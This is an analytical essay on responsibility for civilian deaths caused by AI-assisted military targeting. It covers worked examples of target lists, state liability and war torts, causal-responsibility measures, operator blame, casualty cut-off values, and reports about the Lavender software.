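The rules chosen behind a veil of ignorance depend largely on who is choosing. Smith describes the participants as people within the defence system, and says that the rules must balance their claims. Because none of them could turn out to be a civilian harmed by the decision, they might agree to protect one another, for example by capping every penalty at a delayed promotion. Smith does require the rules to serve ethical values, including the rights of civilians, but a more direct remedy would be to let civilians help choose the rules. They would presumably demand compensation and an explanation, whatever happened to anyone's career.

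Smith presents his account as a supplement to individual moral responsibility, so it can be used to decide who should fairly pay, explain or lose a post when nobody's guilt is clear. It does not show that everyone who receives a share of responsibility deserves blame.

### A threshold, a list and an approval

In a hypothetical case, software scores every building in a district for how likely it is to be an enemy post. Among the 50 buildings with the highest scores, 1 is civilian. Among the next 50, 4 are civilian, and among the next 100, 25 are.

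A designer sets the confidence threshold, the lowest score at which the software recommends a building. The top 100 buildings qualify under a strict threshold, and all 200 qualify under a loose one. A staff officer caps the list at either 50 or 200 buildings, and the software fills it with the highest-scoring buildings that qualify. The commander has 200 minutes to approve the list. Suppose she catches half of the errors with four minutes per building, a fifth with two, and a tenth with one.

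| Threshold | Maximum length | Buildings listed | Civilian buildings listed | Minutes per building | Civilian buildings approved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Loose | 50 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 200 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Loose | 200 | 200 | 30 | 1 | 27 |

The designer's choice of a loose threshold makes no difference when the list is short, so it would have looked harmless if she had tested the software only on short lists. The longer list does more damage by itself, and the two settings together are far worse because they add weaker recommendations and leave the commander less time to check them.

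In the last row, the designer could have prevented 23 of the 27 wrong approvals by setting a strict threshold. The staff officer could have prevented 26.5 by keeping the list short. The commander could have prevented the same number by spending four minutes on each of the top 50 buildings and returning the rest. These figures add up to 76, almost three times the number of wrong approvals. Each person's responsibility in this case therefore does not shrink as more people contribute. This supports Miller's claim that each contributor is responsible for the whole outcome jointly with the others.

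Blame depends on what each person knew. The designer may have known that a quarter of the weaker recommendations were wrong, but not that anyone would use a long list. The staff officer knew the length of the list and perhaps how little time the commander had, but may never have seen the error figures. The commander may not have seen them either, but she knew she was spending one minute on each building. If she approved the list anyway, she has the most to explain, unless a superior had ordered her to get through all 200.

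The case suggests that designers and vendors should tell their customers the error rate at each level of confidence. An average would be misleading here, since 15 per cent of the full list is wrong but only 2 per cent of the top 50. They should also state the conditions in which they tested the software, warn that changing the threshold changes how many civilians may die, and tell every customer about any new weakness they discover after the sale. Buyers still have a duty to ask questions, but a vague warning that results may vary would not fulfil the designers' and vendors' duty to inform them.

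### Duties with names attached

Critics often object that when many people share responsibility, none of them feels it. The designer can say that the staff officer chose the target list, the staff officer can say that the commander approved it, and the commander can say that she trusted the software. Ethicists use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of attributing an outcome to any one contributor.

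Smith teaches military ethics to officers and midshipmen, who learn that preventing war crimes is their responsibility. Defence consultants have shown him the simulations they use to test tactics, which indirectly influence what equipment the armed forces buy. The simulations contain no civilians. According to Smith, the consultants take essentially no responsibility for whether soldiers will have suitable tools to fight within the laws of war, because they leave that to others. This is one man's anecdote, but consultants could act this way without being callous, because their influence on a particular strike years later is too remote for them to feel guilty about it.

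Miller responds by assigning duties to particular posts before anything goes wrong. A post can give its holder a new moral duty, as a lifeguard's does. If she neglects it, she may face discipline, civil costs or, in some cases, criminal sanctions. One consultant could have the duty to include civilians in the simulation, and could not say afterwards that this was someone else's job. In the case of the 200 buildings, the designer would have to send the error figures to the staff officer, who would have to sign to confirm that the list was short enough for the commander to check. The commander would have to return any entries she could not check.

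Giving each person a definite task answers much of the objection, because each can be held responsible for neglecting it. An inquiry can also check whether the staff officer received the figures without first having to settle her share of responsibility for a death.

Mistakes can go unnoticed even when everyone does what their post requires. The designer may report accurate figures from daytime images, and the staff officer may rely on them for images taken at night, without anyone checking that the figures suit the use. Somebody needs the duty to check that each person's work fits with the rest. A technical officer with the authority to suspend the software would be a better choice than the commander, even though Miller already makes the commander the link between analysts and operators. She has a minute for each building, and van Diggelen and colleagues' warning about impossible tasks applies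 to her as much as to an operator.

Even when duties are well designed, there will not always be someone to blame. In the artillery example, the commander had assigned the second check to a reliable sergeant, who collapsed before he could do it. And even if the designer, staff officer and commander all do their jobs, the commander will still approve an average of one civilian building for every two lists of 50.

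### When the state pays

The families in those buildings could look to the state for reparation. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaches its international obligations must make full reparation for the injury. Where possible, it must restore the earlier situation. Otherwise it must pay compensation or give "satisfaction", which may mean admitting the breach, expressing regret or apologising. It may also have to guarantee that it will not repeat the breach. None of this requires a court to find an individual guilty.

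Software does not seem to let the state escape. A research project summarised by CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, concluded that existing law already attributes a wrongful act involving military AI to the state that fields it. According to Bérénice Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, a state can also be responsible at an earlier stage, if it fails to ensure that a system complies with international law when developing or acquiring it. This would cover a ministry that bought the targeting software without asking about its errors. (A 2024 post on Verfassungsblog disputes Boutin's reasoning about fully autonomous systems, because it considers causation irrelevant to attribution.)

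Whether the strike was wrongful is a harder question. The project found that the main obstacle was the unsettled legal status of targeting mistakes. If an honest and careful mistake is lawful, the state has committed no breach and the families have no claim.

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposed a remedy modelled on the part of domestic law that deals with civil wrongs, known as tort law. A war tort would be a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state must answer, whether or not anyone had also committed a war crime. For autonomous weapons, Crootof wants strict liability, which means that the state pays even if everyone took reasonable care. A claimant would have to show that:

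1. she suffered an injury
2. what the weapon did was a serious violation of the laws of war
3. the defendant state had fielded the weapon.

She would not have to prove that any engineer or officer was careless. The state could defend itself by proving that she had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. If it lost, it would owe reparation, usually as money.

Crootof thinks a negligence rule, under which the claimant must prove carelessness, would be nearly impossible to apply to such complicated weapons. It would also do little to limit how often states use them. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks civilians once in 50 releases despite every precaution. The state would pay nothing under negligence, however often it released the weapon. Strict liability would make it pay for about four such attacks in 200 releases but only two in 100, giving it a reason to use the weapon less.

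Crootof says that negligence may be more suitable for weapons that are not autonomous. The families of people killed in a strike that a commander approved might then have to prove carelessness, perhaps from records held by the force that carried out the strike. A negligence rule would also give states a financial reason to keep an officer formally in the loop, even one who spends a minute on each building. Applying the same rule to both kinds of system would be better.

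An earlier disaster shows that a state can compensate victims without anyone accepting blame. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the system to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone in the Navy.

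Crootof notes that the United States offered compensation soon after the attack, and suggests that governments may resist moral blame more than payment. A separate category of war torts might let them accept responsibility without admitting to a crime. That seems plausible, although a government could use it to pay quickly and avoid explaining what its officers did. To prevent this, a settlement would have to include a public account of how the strike happened.

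Victims would also need somewhere to bring a claim. *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (Reisman, 2013) calls compensation in the law of war "depersonalized" because the injured person is not the claimant. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that consent to its jurisdiction. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the 193 members of the United Nations accepted that jurisdiction as compulsory, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. She proposed a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) also considers claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts.

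The 2016 proposal would not help anyone injured in a lawful attack. In a second article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war, however many civilians suffer it. Crootof therefore extends the proposal to lawful acts as well. The families in the headquarters example would then not need to show that the false estimate of 4 deaths made the attack illegal.

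States have been slow to adopt such a rule. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, write that international law often still does not require a state to pay anything for the civilians it kills. They propose a scheme to compensate any civilian harmed by a state's military operations, modelled on an American one that has covered civilian contractors in war zones for eighty years. Governments may find such an insurance scheme easier to accept because paying would not imply fault.

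In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen warns that something close to strict liability for incidental injuries could upset the balance of interests in the laws of war. For example, if an attacker had to compensate every civilian injured near a lawful target, an enemy could make attacks more expensive by placing its weapons among civilians. A tribunal might make an enemy that deliberately endangered civilians pay part of the compensation, without reducing what the victims receive.

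Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that holding individuals to account deters future crimes, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing the guilty condemned, and helps people avoid blaming a whole nation. State compensation does none of this very well, because taxpayers bear the cost and the official who ignored a warning may never hear about the payment. This is a good reason to keep looking for guilty individuals after the state has paid, but not to delay paying the families until the search ends.

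The state could then recover some of the money from its supplier. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the American military could sue a company over a bad product, and contrasted this with the position of a wrongly targeted victim. In the case of the 200 buildings, the company should reimburse the state if it had concealed its error figures. If it had disclosed them and the staff officer had lengthened the list anyway, the state should bear the cost.

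## Does approving a machine's recommendation count as deciding?

Most ways of dividing responsibility give a large share to whoever approves the strike. In the case of the 200 buildings, the commander has the most to explain because she could have sent the list back. But approving a target can mean an hour of study or a single click. If she would have approved the same buildings whatever was in them, she seems to have decided only to follow the software.

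### The share left to the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a person adds to a machine's output. Imagine an observer who sees every recommendation and has to guess whether the force will attack. If the recommendation is enough to guess correctly every time, the person approving it contributes nothing of her own. If it doesn't help at all, the result is entirely up to her. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the observer knows what the machine recommended:

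responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Y is the recommendation, Z is the outcome, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the average entropy of Z that remains when Y is known.

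Suppose the software recommends an attack in half of all cases and no attack in the other half, and an officer reverses 5 per cent of its recommendations at random. Attacks still happen in half of the cases, so H(Z) is 1. An observer who knows the recommendation can be 95 per cent sure of the outcome, which leaves an entropy of

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

The officer's share is therefore about 0.29, although she changes only one outcome in twenty.

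Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral responsibility. The example shows why, since an officer who reverses recommendations at random isn't exercising judgement. The table compares her with three others, assuming that 5 per cent of the software's recommendations of each kind are wrong.

| Officer | Measure | Wrong outcomes per 1,000 cases, on average |
|---|---|---|
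| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 50 |
| Reverses 5 per cent at random | 0.29 | 95 |
| Reverses exactly the 5 per cent that are wrong | 0.29 | 0 |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 | 500 |

The measure shows whether outcomes depart from the recommendations, but not whether anyone had a good reason for the departure. The second and third officers get the same score, although one nearly doubles the number of mistakes and the other removes them all. The coin-tosser scores highest. If the software never made a mistake, an officer who checked every case and rightly agreed would score 0, the same as one who never looked.

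The score also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose software lists 200 of the 10,000 buildings in a city, and an officer rejects 2 of the 200. If only the listed buildings count, the recommendation is the same for every building and doesn't help an observer predict her decision, so the officer's share is 1. If all 10,000 count, her share is about 0.01, because the software has already ruled out nearly all of them. An armed force that wanted to show its officers were in charge could choose to count only the listed buildings.

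The measure is more useful for finding approvals that are unlikely to matter. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simplified weapon whose operator has the last word on every attack. She and the machine look at different signs of whether an object is a target, and she combines the two as well as anyone could. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. It makes no difference whether she must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the same information leads her to the same choice. (The model ignores time pressure, which could make the two arrangements very different in practice.)

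In this model, an operator who knows that the machine is better at the task than she is ought to defer to it, so a low share is not a failing. Her share rises if she and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If the machine is three times as good as she is, such a disagreement can raise her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

A commander who has written her own trade-offs into the software as weights will usually agree with its recommendations, so she scores lower on this measure than one who has to use somebody else's weights and keeps overruling the recommendations. Yet she may have far more influence over who dies. The measure leaves out the influence she has through her weights because it includes only what a person adds to the machine's output.

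An older measure applies to a single past event. It gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for her choice to determine the outcome. If an attack needed the officer's approval, N is 0 and she scores 1, however rarely she overrules the software. Douer and Meyer consider this measure of limited use for designing systems, but both results can be true of the same officer, because she could have stopped this attack even if she hardly ever stops one over a year.

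### Students and a classifier

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments at Tel Aviv University that tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. In the first, 60 students played factory quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and judged whether it came from a group of mostly shorter rectangles, which stood for sound parts, or mostly longer ones, which stood for defective parts. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's result.

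Half of the students saw two groups of rectangles that were fairly easy to tell apart, and the other half saw groups that overlapped heavily. Every student did 100 trials with an accurate classifier and 100 with a poor one. They earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound part, and lost two for accepting a defective part.

The table gives the share that the formula calculates for a perfectly rational person, the share that the students' answers showed, and how much the students felt they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

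| Student's task | Classifier | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students relied less on the poor classifier and felt they had contributed more when they used it, as the model predicted. The prediction was furthest off for students with the hard task and the accurate classifier. They should have left almost everything to the classifier, but they overestimated their own ability. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the coloured square.

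The second experiment gave 30 students the hard task and two accurate classifiers. One weighted mistakes the same way as the students' scoring system. The other weighted missed defects so heavily that it called 65 per cent of the sound parts defective. The students' measured share of responsibility was 43 per cent with the first and 85 per cent with the second, so they did overrule an accurate classifier when its weighting differed from theirs.

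These results run against a common worry about decision support, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If anything, the students trusted the accurate classifier too little. But the set-up kept them alert. They learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they worked in short blocks designed to avoid fatigue. An officer may never find out what was in a building, and may be approving targets at the end of a long shift. Studies have found that people become less attentive when they monitor machines for hours. Devitt (2022) cites research on British naval radar operators, who missed more signals as their watches went on.

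The figures for felt contribution come mostly from asking the students how far they had relied on the classifier, and none of them had caused a death they could feel guilty about. But their answers followed their opinion of the classifier more closely than what they had actually contributed, which does seem relevant to officers. If officers are similar, software with an excellent reputation could make them feel less responsible even if they overrule it as often as before.

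The percentages themselves should not be applied to a headquarters, where people are trained, lives are at stake and a superior may be waiting for an answer. A better test would give officers realistic targets, plant some errors among them and withhold the correct answers until the end.

### The operator as crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people may blame the operator far more than her part in it justifies. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the nearest operator to a car's crumple zone. The operator absorbs the blame as the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and this protects the system.

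One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and more water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

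Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made it worse, but the designers had given them a misleading display, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The older measure, which looks back at a single event, would give the operators a score of 1 if the emergency pumps would have prevented the meltdown, because switching them off would then have settled the outcome. But the operators didn't know enough to be fairly blamed for all of it, so a high causal score doesn't guarantee that an operator had real control.

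Devitt expects the same thing to happen to soldiers who work with targeting software. Armed forces tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", soldiers who deliberately broke the rules. She adds the term "cooked apples" for conscientious people whom an armed force puts in positions where they cannot use their own judgement, and whom the public then wants to punish.

Devitt's civilian example is the experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because frequent alarms distracted the test drivers. It had also cut the crew from two people to one the year before, which left the driver alone for hundreds of miles with almost nothing to do. The driver was on her phone when the car hit Herzberg. According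 to Devitt, the legal case ended with no liability for Uber, and the driver took all the blame.

The driver deserved some of that blame, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The objection is that Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail. A targeting officer who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations in a row is in much the same position when a wrong one appears.

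Devitt also cites the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which 42 people died. The armed forces punished twelve of the sixteen people involved, through measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. Devitt says that no one higher up took responsibility for the human and technical systems that led to the attack. The case only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone, because those punished included a general as well as the aircraft's crew.

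Operators may also blame themselves too much. Devitt wants armed forces to avoid both moral disengagement, in which an operator feels no responsibility, and moral injury, in which she suffers more than her part in the system justifies. To find out which is happening, researchers would go back through a decision with operators and ask when they felt responsible, capable, and free to apply their own considerations. The answers can't settle whether an operator deserves blame, but they can show a designer where an approval has become a formality. For example, several officers might say they stopped feeling free to disagree once the screen showed a confidence score.

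### Advice that a commander cannot check

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, thinks that giving the officer more time and clearer information will not help with some of the machine's most valuable advice.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game baffled the expert commentators. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Later analysis suggested that the move won the game. Simpson, the philosopher who with Müller proposed a tolerance level for autonomous weapons, expects military software to show the same "unpredictable brilliance". It might send a tank into streets where any commander would send infantry. An army gains most from advice its commanders would never have thought of, but they are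 least able to confirm such advice from experience.

A commander who receives a surprising recommendation has to trust either the software or herself. According to Simpson, she can rely only on what is known about the software's general reliability, and finding that out is mainly the job of the people who tested and approved it. If she follows the guidance on using it, she is not to blame for a bad result, but she also has no claim to praise. Responsibility moves to the institutions that authorised the system. Simpson applies this to unsurprising recommendations too. He thinks commanders have a duty to follow the software once their armed force knows that it achieves its aims at less risk to soldiers and civilians.

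Speed can similarly make an approval meaningless. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds, while an operator holds down a button to keep it firing. She is in the loop, but she could not have judged any of the targets. He thinks it would be exploitative to put her there so that the armed force has someone to hold liable.

The argument about surprising advice works better for plans than for targets. Whether a tank should go down a particular street depends on how the enemy will react, which nobody can look up. But an officer can often check by other means whether a building is a headquarters or a clinic, even if she can't follow the software's reasoning, because that is a fact about the present. She can also find out how many civilians live along the tank's route without understanding why the plan would work.

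A commander could also know how reliable the software is when its recommendations surprise her. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 recommendations are good, and that an experienced commander would be surprised by 2 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones. She would then see 19 good surprises and 30 bad ones. The software would be right 95 per cent of the time overall, but only 39 per cent of the time when it surprised her. With other numbers, most of the surprises would be good. Testers could measure this by recording separately how surprising recommendations turn out in exercises. Such a record would have limits because, as Simpson points out, a real enemy adapts in ways that an exercise cannot reproduce.

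AlphaGo also had a clear definition of success. Its designers had it maximise only the chance of winning, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. Simpson notes that this kind of design choice matters much more outside a game. So even a commander who can't judge a plan can ask what the software was designed to achieve and what losses its design allowed.

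### Procedure as insulation

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* takes a much harsher view of commanders who trust an approved system. It compares acting on an algorithm's advice without questioning it to ordering an attack on an unverified report. Confidence scores and validation steps can serve as "moral insulation", so that leaders feel that a procedure authorised the killing and that they did not really choose it. Dividing the work into small technical tasks also makes it easy for everyone involved to feel like a technician.

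A commander can follow the procedure perfectly and still be misled. Software trained in cities may have learned to flag behaviour that is suspicious there but ordinary in the countryside. When deployed in a rural area, it still works as certified, so a commander who checks only the certificate will find nothing wrong. Requiring detailed logs could make this worse if officers learned to produce a tidy log instead of thinking about the target.

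None of this is a reason to avoid the software. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that a commander who chooses a less accurate human process to keep her conscience clear is accepting deaths she could have avoided.

The chapter also uses the example of a ship's captain who loses her command after her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin. This shows that she is accountable for her ship, but it gives no reason to think she deserves blame if she had trained and supervised the crew well. Someone can therefore accept the example and still agree with Simpson that a commander who follows bad advice from an approved system may be blameless.

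The disagreement is about what a commander must find out about a system before relying on it. On the stricter view, a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Simpson leaves most of this to the institutions that test the software, but he expects her to confirm that it suits the setting. On both views, she would be at fault if she moved the software from the city to the countryside without asking where its developers had trained it. The views differ on whether she is at fault for a hidden flaw that the testers missed but she might have found with great effort. Expecting every commander to repeat the testers' work seems unreasonable, but commanders can be expected to know what that work covered.

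### When an approval is a decision

An officer who approves a recommendation decides either to attack the building or only to rely on the software, and she is responsible for whichever decision she made. To count as a decision about the building, her approval must depend on the facts, so that she would probably have refused if the building had been a clinic and evidence of this had been within reach. By this test, a careful officer who rightly agrees every time has made real decisions, even though her causal share is 0. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply a similar test to whole systems.

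Blame requires control and knowledge. For someone approving a target, that means having enough time, information and competence, and being free to refuse.

The time an officer needs to check a target depends on the task. Four minutes might be enough to compare a building with recent images, but not to read a folder of intercepted calls. The commander with 200 buildings caught far fewer errors with one minute per building than with four. Press reports that Israeli officers spent only seconds on targets proposed by software called Lavender raise the same issue. A headquarters should therefore limit the list to the number of targets its officers can check, even if the software can produce more. If an attack is too fast for anyone to judge, the decision has to be made earlier, when someone chooses to switch the system on, and giving an operator a button to hold down adds no human judgment.

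The officer also needs a source of information other than the software. If one program flags the building, summarises the evidence and estimates the number of civilians, a single mistake may affect all three outputs, even if each looks reassuring. A fluent explanation doesn't solve this. Devitt warns that language models can persuade people with reasons that are clear and plausible but incomplete. She found that Palantir, in marketing a language-model platform for defence, promised a secure record of what operators did but did not publicly explain how operators could verify the model's output.

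Software can also be designed to raise doubts. Devitt describes an analysis of over 2,000 incidents of civilian harm that identified several such uses. Software could warn that people have moved into the target area, that the scene has changed since the casualty estimate, or that a building bears a protected symbol. In the headquarters example, a warning that families had moved into the upper floors would have helped the commander more than a higher confidence score.

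A competent officer knows how the software tends to fail and where her own judgement is weak. The students who would have done better to copy the classifier had time and information but misjudged their own ability. Competence can also fade. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that moral judgement depends on practice, so an officer who has approved good recommendations for a year may have become worse at recognising a bad one. She could stay in practice by judging some targets before she sees the software's answer. Exercises with planted errors would show whether this works. The number of errors she catches is better evidence of competence than the number of recommendations she refuses, because she could be refusing at random.

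Finally, she must be able to refuse without ruining her career. Under TNO's goal function, only officers who override a plan could have to explain themselves. Requiring a short explanation for approvals too would remove that bias. Refusals can also lead to deaths, for example if the building really was a headquarters and its staff went on to direct an attack. An officer should have to answer for a careless refusal as well as a careless approval, and an inquiry should judge either decision by what she could have known at the time.

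When one of these conditions is missing, part of the responsibility moves to whoever should have provided it, such as the superior who allowed a minute to check each building. A commander who knows she cannot check a target list and signs it anyway is still responsible for relying on it. The form she signs could let her record that she trusted the software and did not examine the targets herself. Her superiors would then have to decide whether they were willing to attack on that basis.

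## Can the value of lives and targets be fixed before an attack?

If an attack will happen too fast for anyone to judge it, someone has to decide beforehand how many civilian deaths to allow. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to do this by writing down trade-offs for a machine to apply. Armed forces have already used numbers for expected civilian deaths, although people applied them, and their experience shows some of the effects of using such numbers.

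### The American cut-off value

A casualty cut-off value is a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Defense Daily, a trade publication, traces the American version to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. The crew of an armed Predator drone had found Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, walking to his car in Kandahar. The general in charge of the air campaign wanted to attack. A lawyer at US Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians, and Omar drove away.

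Peter Gersten, who ran the drone cell that day, says Central Command held a conference some months later to agree in advance on how many deaths would be acceptable. If the President had accepted 6 deaths and analysts expected 4, the general could attack and the lawyers would have to allow it. Gersten thinks drones created the demand for such numbers. Commanders, and sometimes a single pilot, had previously judged proportionality, but now people far away could watch the same video and had time to argue.

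According to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, the military worked out each value in secret, the President and the Secretary of Defense approved it, and it became part of the rules of engagement. Special forces and ordinary air forces could have different values in the same country. An officer who expected more deaths than the value allowed had to ask someone higher up, in some cases the President. Human Rights Watch noted that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise every target with an estimate of more than 30 civilian casualties.

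| Campaign | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, later in the war | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, during the surge of American troops | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, early in the campaign against Islamic State | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, later in that campaign | 5 | BuzzFeed News |

Accounts differ on when the threshold of zero expected civilian deaths for Iraq and Syria ended. Defense Daily puts the change at the end of 2016, but in April of that year Military Times (2016) had already quoted officials who described a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. The Pentagon had also given the campaign's commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, more authority to approve strikes that might kill civilians, because targets could disappear while he waited for his superiors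 to respond.

In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, who helped select targets in Iraq in 2003 and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, thinks the values served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates. His team had used old census figures, and the armed forces hardly ever compared the deaths they expected with those they caused.

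A cut-off value for civilian deaths cannot stop a strike when nobody expects the deaths. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

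### Who approves, and at what price

A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the value was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", not of deciding whether to attack. Suppose a colonel's cut-off is 5. She has the authority to approve a strike expected to kill 4 civilians, but if the target is one empty truck, the strike may still be disproportionate and therefore unlawful. A strike on a headquarters that is expected to kill 8 civilians has to go to a general, who may well approve it.

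Another method is to give each life a fixed value in points. At 10 points per death, an attack on a headquarters worth 100 points could be justified with at most 10 expected deaths, and an attack on a truck worth 20 points with at most 2. This value can also decide between two plans that are both under the colonel's cut-off, such as the immediate and the night attack on the headquarters.

Values assigned to lives can also be added up across strikes, whereas a cut-off applies to each strike separately. The colonel could approve ten strikes in a week, each expected to kill 4 civilians, without anyone above her agreeing to any of the 40 expected deaths. A single strike expected to kill 6 would have gone to the general for approval.

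The American values also did not start from a judgement of what each target was worth. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine contains a table equating a tank with two civilian casualties. Politics also influenced the values. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) attributed the value of zero for Afghanistan to the harm that civilian deaths did to relations with the Afghan government. If software used these values to measure the worth of a life, it would value an Afghan life far more than an Iraqi one, for reasons that had nothing to do with either person.

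Officers could still come to treat a cut-off as the number of civilian deaths a target was worth, or as permission to strike. BuzzFeed News reports that an American intelligence official asked a drone team how they decided when too many civilians were present. "As long as it's under 10," a soldier answered, "we're good to take the shot." The soldier was treating a rule about who must approve a strike as a rule about whether to carry it out. Cut-offs also came closer to measuring a target's worth in civilian lives when they varied by target. Gersten says that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while a low-level commander typically had 0.

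### Lavender

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe officers using numbers as permission to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham, describes decision-support software that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. Abraham's sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

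According to Nordot's summary of the investigation, these officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths when it attacked a low-level member of Hamas. For a Hamas commander it authorised as many as 100, as when it flattened an apartment block on 31 October 2023. Longreads (2024) adds that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone. One officer said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male.

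The reported error rate was about 10 per cent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples, a person with the same name as a Hamas member and a person who had inherited a phone number. Checking that the target was male would not have caught either mistake if the person was a man. At about 20 seconds per person, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 people in about 206 hours.

The army disputes this account. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report, says the army denied using AI to identify terrorists or causing excessive civilian casualties. The army said it reviews targets carefully before strikes and chooses munitions on both operational and humanitarian grounds. Reconciling the two accounts, if possible, would require the logs and written orders.

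If the officers' figures are right, the limit on bystander deaths mattered far more than the software's mistakes. Of every ten people attacked as junior members of Hamas, nine would really be members. At a limit of 20 bystanders per strike, the ten strikes could kill up to 200 bystanders as well as the person marked by mistake. That is a maximum of about 22 civilians for each real member, though the actual number killed could be lower. Perfect software would have reduced this maximum only to 20. The comparison supports DeWees and colleagues' claim that whoever sets the trade-off makes the main moral decision, and suggests that an inquiry should look first at whoever authorised the limit.

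### Clearer responsibility or routine killing

Setting a number before an attack can help a later inquiry. The Pentagon investigated a strike on an Islamic State checkpoint near Hatra, in northern Iraq, that had probably killed four civilians, including a child. According to BuzzFeed News, the investigation found that the strike had violated the cut-off value for civilian deaths, which was zero. Without that number, the investigators would have had to argue about how many deaths the checkpoint was worth.

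Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the values made the armed forces discuss acceptable casualties before a campaign. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence of a link between lower values and better outcomes for civilians. That link could partly reflect easier fighting in places where commanders felt able to set a low value. But commanders also have a reason to look for alternatives when they know their superiors will ask about every expected death.

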